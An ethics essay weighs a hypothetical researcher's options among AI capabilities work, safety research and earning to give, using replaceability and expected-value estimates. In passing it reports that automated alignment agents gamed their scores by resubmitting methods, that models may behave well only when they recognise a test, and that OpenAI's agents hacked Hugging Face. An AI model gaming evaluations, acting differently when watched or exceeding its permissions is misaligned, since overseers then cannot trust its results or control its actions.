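The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His first example is a scientist who uses it to justify taking a job developing chemical and biological weapons. Glover distinguishes this excuse from another that people often confuse with it, that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

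His reply to the claim about small contributions is a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans and eats the beans. Every bandit has obviously harmed somebody. The following week the bandits have scruples, so each takes just one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers still have nothing to eat.

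Glover concludes that harms too small to notice still count, and that we should add them up. Each bandit took a hundred beans each week, so he did as much harm in the second week as in the first. By the same reasoning, if Dana raises everyone's chance of dying by one in a billion, we should add up that small harm across all eight billion people.

But the story doesn't refute the scientist's excuse, because if one bandit stays at home and another man goes in his place, the villagers are just as hungry. Glover accepts that someone who judges acts by their consequences has to take such an excuse seriously. He also points out that it ignores side effects. What a person agrees to do may change her and influence other people.

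Even on those terms, the excuse works only if somebody else would do the job and do it equally well. In offer A, neither condition quite holds, because the next candidate is slightly worse and leaves a gap at a rival company. If Dana says she would make no difference, she is claiming the figure is 0 when her best estimate is 0.8. She would have a better case for a routine job at a company that turned away hundreds of suitable people.

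Even if she would make no difference at all, she would have lost one reason to refuse A without gaining any reason to accept it. She couldn't defend the job as a way of making AI safer, because her taking it would change nothing. And the constraint against knowingly endangering people might still apply, as it does to the person who shoots before the hitman can.

The excuse also depends on how many people are deciding. Suppose ten people could do a harmful job and each would accept it because the other nine would. Each is right that refusing alone would achieve nothing, but if all ten refused, the job would stay empty. A company could easily replace any one employee who signed the July letter about slowing AI development, but would struggle to replace hundreds who left together. If Dana can persuade others to refuse with her, she shouldn't estimate her impact as if she were acting alone.

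### Errors in these estimates

Many people take replacement into account only when it excuses them. Suppose Dana wants to work at the frontier company and is comparing A with B. She tells herself that A would do little harm because the next candidate would contribute nearly as much, and that B would do a lot of good because she would produce 1.0 units of safety research. She has subtracted the next candidate's work from the harm but not from the good. If she uses the chain for one offer, she must use it for the others, even if that makes her favourite look worse.

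Calculations of output also leave out influence on colleagues. Measured by output alone, Coxon's resignation meant that Anthropic lost one researcher, whom it could replace. But his thread announcing it had more than 170 million views within days, according to Klainerman, who mentions it with disapproval. Researchers still at the company also publicly supported his warning. Hardly any resignation gets that much attention, so Dana shouldn't expect hers to, but she should still count more ordinary influence. If there is a 10 percent chance that a talented friend will follow her into capabilities work, her estimate for A should include a tenth of what the friend would contribute. If she would persuade a team at the company to test its models more carefully, that counts in the job's favour.

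Finally, people state these numbers more precisely than the evidence supports. Dana's 14,000 expected lives came from a chain of guesses. If the risk is only 1 percent, safety research removes a hundredth of it, returns are logarithmic and the simple analysis is right, her figure drops to about 10 lives. If the risk is 25 percent, safety research removes a fifth of it, returns don't diminish and nobody would replace her, it rises to 200,000. If her research might speed up dangerous systems, the true figure could be negative.

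A range that wide is nearly useless for deciding how much Dana should sacrifice, but she can still use the method to compare safety jobs. The world's population and the probability of extinction are the same whether she takes B or C, so she can ignore them when comparing the two. She needs to know how much more useful her work would be in one job than in the other, and who would do each job if she didn't.

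## Choosing among safety posts

In Singer's pond example, you have to wade in only if it would help the drowning child, nobody else has hold of him, you can reach him, and you won't drown yourself. Safety research is required of Dana, rather than merely good, under similar conditions. The work has to reduce risk, the field has to need more people, she has to be suited to it, and the sacrifice has to be bearable. She can check the first three conditions before deciding how large a sacrifice she must accept.

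### How safety research speeds up AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows why safety work doesn't always reduce risk. A language model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers correct this by asking people to pick the better of two answers from the model. They train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the first model until the second scores its answers highly. The same procedure can teach a model both to write clearer business letters and to refuse to help build a bomb.

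Safety research can speed up AI development by making systems more useful. As 80,000 Hours explains, people are more likely to adopt AI systems, and to build on them, if the systems do what people want. Better products also attract investment, which pays for faster progress. So a technique that safety researchers value may have left them less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance, but says people disagree strongly about which research does.

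Whether a safety technique reduces risk overall depends on how much safer it makes AI and how much sooner it brings dangerous AI. Suppose that safety researchers steadily lower the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point over ten years. A technique that lowers it by another 0.05 points achieves as much as the whole field does in six months, so it reduces the risk overall only if it brings dangerous AI less than six months closer. Nobody has measured either effect for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

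### Whether technical safety research does net harm

The critics who consider all work at frontier companies irresponsible could extend their argument to technical safety research anywhere. Researchers who fix a model's visible faults make it easier to sell, but they may do nothing about the faults most likely to cause a catastrophe, which could stay hidden until a model is powerful enough to cause one. Good results on safety tests also reassure executives and governments, who then allow systems they would otherwise have held back. The world might therefore be safer if models remained obviously unreliable.

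One reply is that companies want reliable products and would have fixed the visible faults anyway. That is probably true, but then the safety researchers who fixed them deserve little credit for making the models safer.

A better reply is that plenty of safety research doesn't help companies sell AI products. Someone who shows that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test gives the company a reason to delay the model's release. Even people who want governments to halt the most dangerous development have a reason to support such research. Joe Carlsmith, who favours such a halt, points out that many versions of it are meant to buy time to learn how to make AI safe, so someone has to do that research. He thinks parts of the AI safety community have worried too much about accidentally speeding up AI, though he sees arguments on both sides.

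The worry that safety research gives false reassurance is harder to answer, because a flawed safety test does the most damage when everyone trusts it. But this is a reason to do the research carefully and publish its weaknesses, not to stop testing.

The critics are therefore right about some projects but not about the field as a whole. Dana can ask of any project whether a company that cared only about profit would pay for it. If so, her work on it would add little to safety and might speed up AI development.

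### Which harms count

Researchers also disagree about what safety research should prevent. Some study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination or leaks of private information. They can identify victims and check whether a remedy works, and some complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms. Others try to prevent catastrophes that haven't happened, because one would kill so many people that even slightly reducing its probability is worth a great deal.

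Funders don't agree on this either. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform that funds charitable projects, notes that the largest funder's programme for new organisations automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, however, also includes AI's effects on young people in its programme.

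Whether a job meets a duty of beneficence depends on the good it does, not on whether it is called safety research. Dana's estimates of the lives she might save as a safety researcher ran from about 10 to 200,000. If the true figure is near 10, she might do more good by finding out why a hospital's AI system misdiagnoses some patients. Someone who has studied the evidence and considers extinction very unlikely could meet the duty through that kind of work. Dana thinks a catastrophe is a real possibility, so she has more reason to work on preventing one.

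### People and money in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 more on policy, governance and advocacy. The same author had counted 300 and 100 in 2022. The estimates are guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and those for companies look low, with only 40 technical researchers at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. One reader noticed that the author kept revising old counts upward, and inferred that the true current number was probably 50 to 100 percent higher. Even doubling the estimate gives only about 1,200 technical safety researchers worldwide.

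Funding has grown much faster than the number of technical researchers. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The 13 funders in Manifund's table add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough because some funders give to one another, two have no figure for 2025, and the 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its AI grants. But even if the true total only doubled, it grew far faster than the number of researchers, which had been rising by about 21 percent a year.

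Coefficient Giving concludes that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". Having a billion dollars to give away probably influences this view, but its spending suggests that the view is sincere. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and agreed to give $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians 12 days after first discussing it. It also encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries.

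### Who gets hired

MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, offered places to 126 of its 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, or 5.7 percent, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). About 90 percent of applicants passed the first screening. A scoring system then cut 1,187 of them, largely so that mentors would have a manageable number to review. Mentors ranked 189 of the rest, and a third of those went on a waiting list.

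Job applicants tell similar stories. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, complained that every new role on the 80,000 Hours job board seems to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. Coefficient Giving announced in September that it was "hiring aggressively", but Manifund found no open roles on Coefficient's careers page in mid-October.

Both sides can be right, because the shortage is mainly of senior people. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that there are too few experienced researchers to supervise newcomers. Organisations therefore hire only people who need very little supervision, and promising candidates can't get the experience they need to become senior. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers struggle to find people who can lead work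 independently and who care deeply about AI risk.

Advertised jobs fit this pattern. Of 69 posts open at eight safety organisations in June 2026, 46 percent had an explicitly senior title and 6 percent were open to people early in their careers, according to *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026). The sample is small and misses jobs that organisations fill through personal contacts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* proposes that organisations share details of very promising candidates they have rejected, which suggests that good applicants are not scarce.

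A new graduate may therefore have a duty to apply for safety jobs, but not to get one. If twenty organisations turn her down, she isn't to blame for taking other work. Dana's position is different because she might be able to supervise people. Suppose her own research adds 0.7 units, as it did in the calculation of who would replace her, and she also supervises three newcomers who each do 0.2 units of work that nobody would otherwise have done. She then adds 1.3 units, almost twice as much as through her research alone.

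She also has better evidence than most people that she is suited to the work, since two employers have offered it to her. Lack of training doesn't by itself excuse a researcher without such offers, because MATS takes engineers and senior researchers who are moving into the field as well as students, and BlueDot Impact gives grants of up to $200,000 to people changing careers. But even skilled researchers do poor work when it bores them, so someone who would do safety work only out of guilt has reason to think that she isn't suited to it.

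### What automated researchers can do

AI systems may soon do part of the work that the field needs people for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to correct in smaller models. The faults ranged from social bias and leaks of private information to deception and power seeking. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes, checked the scores and tried again. It could also read the other agents' results.

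The scores came from three to five tests for each fault. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60 to 80 percent has closed half of the gap to 100 percent. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if even one test shows no improvement. They also kept a test hidden from the agents, and disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the result on the hidden test.

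For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. At those rates, 48 hours of work by five agents would cost about $960, not counting the computers that trained the models, while eight hours of one person's work would cost $1,200.

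The comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each person submitted an idea without seeing its score, whereas the agents' best result came from roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. Researchers at frontier companies might have done better. The agents cheated in 2.4 percent of their attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score. The tests are only a rough guide to how a model behaves in use, and nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive further training. Two of the three authors were working at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and Anthropic sells the model they tested.

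In a smaller experiment, the agent was Claude Sonnet 5, and it worked on a slightly more capable model, an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. It spent about 60 hours creating training data, which raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 percent on the same tests. The tests covered only the ten faults, so the gap between the two versions could be much larger on other faults.

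Tests for all these faults existed before the agents started. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), including Irving, who now leads Resolution, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the hardest parts of safety research have no such tests. Somebody has to decide what a good test score implies about a system too dangerous to try out, and how much confidence a collection of results justifies. Suppose ten studies find a model safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of missing a danger. The chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 10 billion if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 10 if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

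Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make such errors harder to find, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Developers train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents built on the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. In most sciences, later experiments expose an error, but in AI safety research a company might release a dangerous system before anybody found the error.

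Dana would add little by inventing training methods for well-understood faults, because she would be competing with an agent that costs $4 an hour. She would add much more by designing tests for faults that no existing test covers, or by judging whether a large body of automated research really shows that a model is safe. As automated research gets cheaper, there will be more of it to judge. Agents may eventually do this work well too, which gives her a reason to start soon.

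### Inside or outside a company

Some of this work needs models that only a company has. An outside group could repeat most of what Chen and colleagues did, because the small models are free to download and anyone can pay to use Claude. But the experiment on the unfinished Opus 4.8 needed a model that Anthropic hadn't released.

An insider may also influence what her company does, and sometimes what its rivals do. In 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy that tied its safety precautions to how dangerous its models became. 80,000 Hours thinks this helped prompt similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind within a year, but it advises people not to make changing a company's culture a big part of their reason for joining. Carlsmith is wary of plans that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing at serious cost to its business. Dana would probably find it easier to persuade a company to run another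 test than to abandon a profitable model.

She would give up some freedom to speak in return for access. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or to reveal that they had signed. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry, but 80,000 Hours warns that a company could still put pressure on people who leave.

Carlsmith negotiated his terms before he joined Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, but may write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expects some difficulties, because he will know things he can't reveal, colleagues may influence him informally, and readers will treat him as an Anthropic employee whatever he writes. If he could no longer write what he wanted to, he would consider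 that a strong reason to leave. Few new employees have a reputation as a writer to bargain with, so Dana might not get such good terms.

Outsiders can also check what companies do. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research helped run an independent investigation. An OpenAI employee might have known more about the agents, but she couldn't have been independent. She might also find it hard to become an investigator later, because governments and outside evaluators may hesitate to hire someone from a frontier company, especially if she still owns shares in it.

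Non-profits aren't completely independent either. More than half of the $1.85 billion in funding expected for 2026 comes from Coefficient Giving, and many organisations would find it hard to criticise a funder that large. But they would have less to lose by criticising a frontier company, unless they also took its money.

The choice also depends on where other safety researchers work. Carlsmith takes seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of them. They may come to think alike and grow reluctant to criticise the company, and some would be more useful in a government or at a rival. A bad decision by Anthropic could also affect a large part of the field at once. Carlsmith sees some benefit in having many colleagues with the same concerns, and he joined because he thought the job there suited him best. He accepts that joining made the concentration worse.

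### Offers B and C

Dana should find out what she would actually work on before she chooses between safety research at the frontier company (offer B) and at the non-profit (offer C). The better employer depends on the project:

| Project | Better offer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out why an unreleased model deceives people | B | Outsiders can't study the model |
| Stopping thieves from copying a model | B | The company controls the computers |
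| Checking a company's claim that its model is safe | C | The company shouldn't judge itself |
| Supervising new researchers | Whichever has fewer supervisors | More newcomers can start work |

For a project that she could do equally well in either place, C looks better. In the earlier example, B would add 0.6 units of safety research and C would add 0.7. Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that the company would move her to work that speeds up AI and does 0.4 units of harm. The expected value of B is then

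(0.8 × 0.6) − (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.4 units.

If access to unreleased models would double the value of her safety research there, the answer changes:

(0.8 × 1.2) − (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.88 units.

She can improve B by asking, before she accepts, for written terms on what she will work on and what she may publish. If the company refuses to put either in writing, that suggests she would have less freedom there. She can also find out whether the company already employs dozens of people with her skills while the non-profit has nobody to lead a team. If so, C would be even better.

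If these answers are satisfactory, both jobs meet the first three conditions, and Dana could fulfil a duty to do safety research in either. The numbers 0.7 and 0.4 can give her a reason to prefer C, but they are too rough to show that taking B would be wrong.

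## Earning and giving from an AI salary

Instead of doing safety research herself, Dana could take a better-paid job and pay other people to do it. Since she believes that AI could cause a catastrophe, she shouldn't fund them by doing capabilities work (offer A) unless she has good evidence that the company makes a catastrophe less likely. But some researchers will reject the argument for that constraint, and others have well-paid offers outside AI, where it doesn't apply. They need to know whether donating would do more good than doing safety research themselves.

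### MacAskill's four reasons

MacAskill thinks a typical graduate who wants to do good should earn to give in a harmless job rather than work for a charity. In his main example, Sophie could work as a doctor in a poor country for $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 in a lucrative career and give away $100,000 of it. He gives four reasons for choosing the lucrative career: the pay gap, the flexibility of money, uncertainty about which causes matter most, and replaceability.

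The pay gap would let Sophie fund a doctor to replace her and a second doctor as well. Dana's gap is wider, since offer A pays five times as much as the non-profit (offer C). But a donation funds research only if there are researchers to hire, and the safety field has a greater shortage of experienced people than of money. Much of Dana's pay gap is also in shares. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, so a $1,000,000 package would be mostly equity. If $600,000 of Dana's pay came in shares and their price halved before she could sell, the gap between A and C would shrink from $800,000 to $500,000.

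Money is flexible because a donor can support whichever organisation does the most good, while a worker can help only the one that hires her. MacAskill cites an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries achieve 60 times as much as the median programme for the same money. Sophie would therefore save many more lives by funding the best programme than by working for a typical one. Dana gains less from this flexibility, because C already lets her work on a problem she considers among the world's most important. She would gain more if the non-profit were mediocre, or if she wanted to support work she would be bad at, such as political campaigning.

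MacAskill also expects people's views about the best causes to change over the next thirty years, and a donor can switch causes more easily than a doctor can retrain. This flexibility matters less to someone who fears a catastrophe within a decade, but the needs of AI safety may change faster than a researcher can retrain. If automated researchers take over work that people do now, the field will need more computing power and fewer junior staff, and a donor can pay for either.

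Replaceability is the reason for earning to give that weakens most when the job is in AI. As a doctor, Sophie would mostly do work that the next candidate could have done. As a donor, she displaces someone who would probably have given very little, so nearly all her donations are additional. Dana's rivals for offer A may be more generous than Sophie's. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its programme for donating equity. Suppose that the next candidate for A has a 50 percent chance of giving $150,000 a year and would otherwise give nothing. If Dana takes the job and gives $400,000 a year, charities gain $325,000 a year in expectation.

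Sophie could ignore the harm she would do in a petrochemical job because whoever took it instead would do as much, but Dana can't ignore the harm of taking A because she would probably speed up capabilities work a little.

MacAskill puts a conservative estimate on each of his reasons and multiplies them. He guesses that a graduate could fund two charity workers, that their charity could be ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have worked for, and that half the good she would have done there would happen anyway. She would then do 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 times as much good by giving. Most of that comes from switching to a better charity, and Dana has already found one.

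*If you want to do the most good*, a post on an Oxford University ethics blog, reports that he later came to think only a "small proportion" of people should aim to earn to give, partly because effective altruist organisations said they were shorter of talent than of money. The post argues that he should have mentioned harm as well. A banker can easily work out how many lives her donations save, but hardly anyone can work out how much damage she does at the bank. She also shares responsibility for that damage with her colleagues, so it troubles her less.

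The same post objects that replaceability could justify any job, even drug dealing, as long as somebody worse would otherwise do it. Richard Yetter Chappell suggested a limit in the comments: people may appeal to replaceability unless the job involves violating someone's rights. The post's author replied with an example of ten hitmen who each give the same victim a dose of poison that would be harmless without the other nine. The job is still reprehensible. Chappell's limit is sensible, and it explains why a hitman can't excuse himself by donating his fee. But it doesn't settle whether Dana may take A, because people disagree about whether a company violates your rights by exposing you to a small risk of death.

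### How much research Dana could fund

Suppose that Dana takes A, gives $400,000 a year to safety research and keeps $600,000, before tax. A researcher costs the non-profit $250,000 a year, including $50,000 for computing and other expenses, so her gift pays for

400,000 ÷ 250,000 = 1.6 researchers.

Suppose each of them adds 0.6 units of safety research, after allowing for their inexperience and for the work they would have done otherwise. Dana's gift then adds 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 units, compared with the 0.7 she would add by taking C. If the field already has plenty of money and each extra dollar does half as much, her gift adds only 0.48 units.

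Dana then has to subtract the harm she does in the job. Suppose, as before, that a capabilities researcher raises the chance of extinction by one in a million over a career. If one unit of safety research saves an expected 20,000 lives out of 8 billion, it lowers that chance by 2.5 in a million. The harm cancels 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4 units, which leaves Dana with 0.56 units if money is scarce and 0.08 if it is plentiful.

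She could also combine safety research at the frontier company (offer B) with donations. B pays $700,000, so she could give $100,000 and still keep as much as she would in A:

| | Dana keeps | Units added if money is scarce | Units added if money is plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes C | $200,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Takes B, gives $100,000 | $600,000 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Takes A, gives $400,000 | $600,000 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
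| Takes A, gives $800,000 | $200,000 | 1.52 | 0.56 |

Each figure for B includes 0.6 units from her own research. A 20 percent chance that the company would move her to harmful work would lower each figure by 0.2, but B would still beat A for someone who wants to keep $600,000.

Offer A does best only if money is scarce and Dana gives away everything above C's salary. Even then, A loses its advantage over C if her work there raises the chance of extinction by about 3 in a million instead of 1 in a million. She can't tell which figure is right, so she would be justifying the best-paid of her three offers with a guess about the harm.

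A trading firm outside AI would be a much better place to earn to give. If it also paid $1,000,000, Dana could give $400,000 and add the full 0.96 units while money is scarce. For someone with an offer like that and no particular talent for safety research, earning to give may well be the best choice.

### Giving to global health

Dana could also give to charities whose results are easier to measure. GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, recommends groups that provide malaria medicine, bed nets, vaccines and nutritional supplements for children, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. GiveWell has estimated for years that its best charities can save a life for a few thousand dollars. At a round $5,000 per life, donating $400,000 a year would save 80 lives a year, or 1,600 over twenty years.

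Dana's central estimate for a career at C was 14,000 expected lives, almost nine times as many. But less favourable assumptions brought that estimate down to 10, so it could easily be wrong by more than a factor of nine. If she distrusts it, bed nets have the advantage that she can be fairly confident of saving somebody.

The 1,600 lives Dana would save are one five-millionth of the world's population, so if her work in A raised the chance of extinction by more than one in five million, she would cause more expected deaths than she prevented. If it raised the chance by one in a million, she would cause an expected 8,000 deaths. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely would put both the benefit of C and the harm of A close to zero, but would still count the 80 lives saved each year. She could reasonably take the high salary and buy bed nets with it.

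Poverty charities may also be able to spend large sums without much loss of effectiveness. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, has spent months preparing for more donations. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press article published by KSL, reports that the charity has been stockpiling phones, at about $15 each, for people who don't own one. Singer told the same reporters that AI wealth offers a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty.

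### What AI employees have pledged

In January 2026, Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that wealthy people have "an obligation" to help with the inequality that AI may cause. At the offer price of $83 a share, the pledge was worth $112 billion.

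The co-founders would give up much less power than money. They jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that each founder keeps a say in using those votes as long as he or she retains 2 percent of the ordinary shares held at the time of the listing. But the founders don't have complete control, because a separate trust can appoint most of the board.

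Anthropic also encourages its employees to give by matching the shares they donate. It adds three shares for each one donated by a longer-serving employee, and one for each donated by newer staff. One employee says the company will match at most half of an equity grant. Newer staff can have up to a quarter matched, according to a careers page quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. A longer-serving employee with $10 million in shares could therefore give $5 million, and the company would add $15 million. A newer employee with the same amount could give $2.5 million, and the company would add another $2.5 million.

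Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion more at $95 a share. That average match of 2.3 to one implies that roughly two thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher rate. Shareholders bear the expense of the match, as The Information's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* pointed out before the listing, but most of them would presumably have given away less of the money.

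While money is scarce, a company match would make A with a $400,000 gift better than C, but still worse than B. If $600,000 of her pay in A came as shares, a newcomer's match would add $150,000 to her gift, and she would add 0.92 units after subtracting the harm, compared with 0.7 at C. The company would also match her donations in B. If $300,000 of her pay there came as shares, the match would add $75,000 to her $100,000 gift, and she would add 1.02 units altogether.

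OpenAI has been slower to help its employees give. It let current and former staff donate eligible shares about 18 months later than it had promised, according to a source who spoke to The Verge, and gave them little time to take part. It had used the promise to attract recruits.

### When the money can move

Until recently, Anthropic's employees could sell shares only when the company arranged a sale. In February 2026 it allowed current and former staff to sell up to $6 billion worth, Transformer reports. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November. They opened at $111.50, well above the offer price, but closed at $87.64 on 23 November.

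In December 2026, Anthropic is a listed company, but most of the wealth its employees have pledged still can't reach charities. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day of trading, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Most of them must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, until May 2027 at the latest. The founders must wait up to a year, but may be able to sell some shares in the spring.

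The pledges also differ in how firmly they bind people:

| Pledge | Legally binding? | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' 80 percent | No | Some in spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Employees' matched equity | Yes, by one employee's account | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Giving What We Can's 10 percent | No | Whenever the donor chooses |

In a filing, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled on amounts, dates or recipients. Many employees use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that hold a donation until the donor recommends a recipient. A donor can't take the money back, but the law doesn't require the fund to pay out a minimum each year. A binding pledge can therefore guarantee that the money goes to charity, but not that it gets there in time to reduce the danger it is meant to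 address.

### More money than the field can use

If a tenth of the $76 billion in employees' pledges and matching shares went to AI safety over ten years, it would add $760 million a year, about 40 percent of what the field's main funders expected to spend in 2026. The best projects would probably get funded early, and later donors would have to support weaker ones. Before the listing, Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, pointed out that if a lot of money is about to reach the charities you support, your own donation does more good now than it will afterwards. Dana would be starting her job just as that money arrived, and her own shares would take years to vest.

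She could partly avoid this problem by supporting groups that other AI employees neglect. Transformer expects organisations that want to stop or slow AI development, such as PauseAI, to receive little of Anthropic's money. If she thinks they do useful work, she could give to them, and each dollar might do more there than in a field that her colleagues fund heavily. Her judgement as a donor therefore matters more than the size of her salary.

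### Watchdogs that can't take the money

Some of the most valuable safety organisations test AI companies' models or check their claims, and they can't do this credibly if they depend on those companies for money. METR told Transformer that it refuses donations from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it has also turned down other gifts to protect its impartiality.

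Others are less strict. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from the large companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have no published policy on donations from those companies' employees. Transformer has its own conflicts of interest, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, but its publisher doesn't accept personal donations from staff at frontier companies.

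Anthropic's safety policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Yet Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the organisations that might review it. If a reviewer got 60 percent of its budget from people with shares in the company it was reviewing, it might still report a serious danger, but outsiders would have good reason to wonder what it had left out.

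Donors could reduce the problem by giving through a fund that pools many people's money and makes its own decisions. The reviewer would no longer know whom it had to please, though it might still suspect that a damaging report would shrink the fund. AI employees could avoid the problem entirely by leaving watchdogs to other donors and supporting something else. Dana's money from A would then be of little use for the kind of work she could do herself at C, where she could check a company's claims without owing it anything.

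### Donors who stop giving

People who intend to give don't always do so. Fore reported in a January article that, according to critics of the Giving Pledge, most of the billionaires who promised most of their wealth to charity have yet to follow through. The philosopher Émile Torres told Transformer that effective altruists have worried for years about people losing their commitment, and that some of the movement's leaders have lost theirs. David Callahan, who edits a publication on philanthropy, said that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy. But he expects Anthropic's founders to give eventually, since they have few other uses for so much money.

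Suppose Dana plans to give $400,000 a year for ten years, but after each year there is a 10 percent chance that she stops for good. She will give for 6.5 years on average, and so fund about two thirds of the research that ten full years of giving would. People leave non-profits too, so we should reduce our estimate of C's benefits by a similar amount. But if Dana stays in A after she stops giving, she keeps adding to the danger with nothing to offset it, whereas if she leaves C she only stops helping.

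MacAskill recommends that donors announce their plans publicly, so that stopping would embarrass them, or sign a deed that legally obliges them to give. He also worries that they will burn out in jobs they dislike, and suggests they spend holidays visiting the projects they fund. A deed would do more than a holiday to keep donors giving, and it would be easy to arrange. If Dana refused to sign one, she would have less reason to trust her own plan.

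### Fortunes that disappear

Charities already lost one such fortune in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been among the leading funders of effective altruism, and was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. Organisations that had counted on grants from his foundation never got them, and some that had received money had to return it.

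Anthropic sells a real product, and Kaufman argues that nobody would claw back donations of equity its employees had earned legitimately, even if the AI industry collapsed. That seems right, but the shares could lose most of their value before the employees donate them. Canelakes calculates that the expected value of the employees' and company's commitments fell from $156 billion to about $144 billion between the first day of trading and the following Monday. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

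Bankman-Fried's donations may have done a great deal of good, but they came partly from money that belonged to FTX's customers. A donor who thinks mainly about how much good her next million will do may become careless about how she gets it.

### Whether donations can offset harm

Suppose Dana admits that capabilities work does some harm but promises to make up for it. Carbon offsetting suggests this is sometimes possible. Carbon dioxide mixes in the atmosphere, so if you emit a tonne and prevent somebody else from emitting a tonne, the climate is the same as if you had done neither. MacAskill notes that if you prevent two tonnes for the tonne you emit, you have made some people better off and nobody worse off.

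Other harms don't cancel in this way. Suppose a factory owner knowingly poisons a well, killing three people, and then pays for vaccines that save thirty children in another country. The victims' families have exactly the complaint they had before. An act consequentialist would say that thirty lives outweigh three, but most people think the owner wronged the three victims and can't make up for it by helping other people.

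The risk of extinction is more like carbon dioxide than like the poisoned well, because it threatens everyone at once. If Dana's work raised the risk by one in a million and her donations to safety research lowered it by the same amount, everyone would be as safe as if she had done neither. To offset her work, she would need to fund 0.4 units of research, which would cost about $167,000 a year if money is scarce, and only donations beyond that would make anyone safer.

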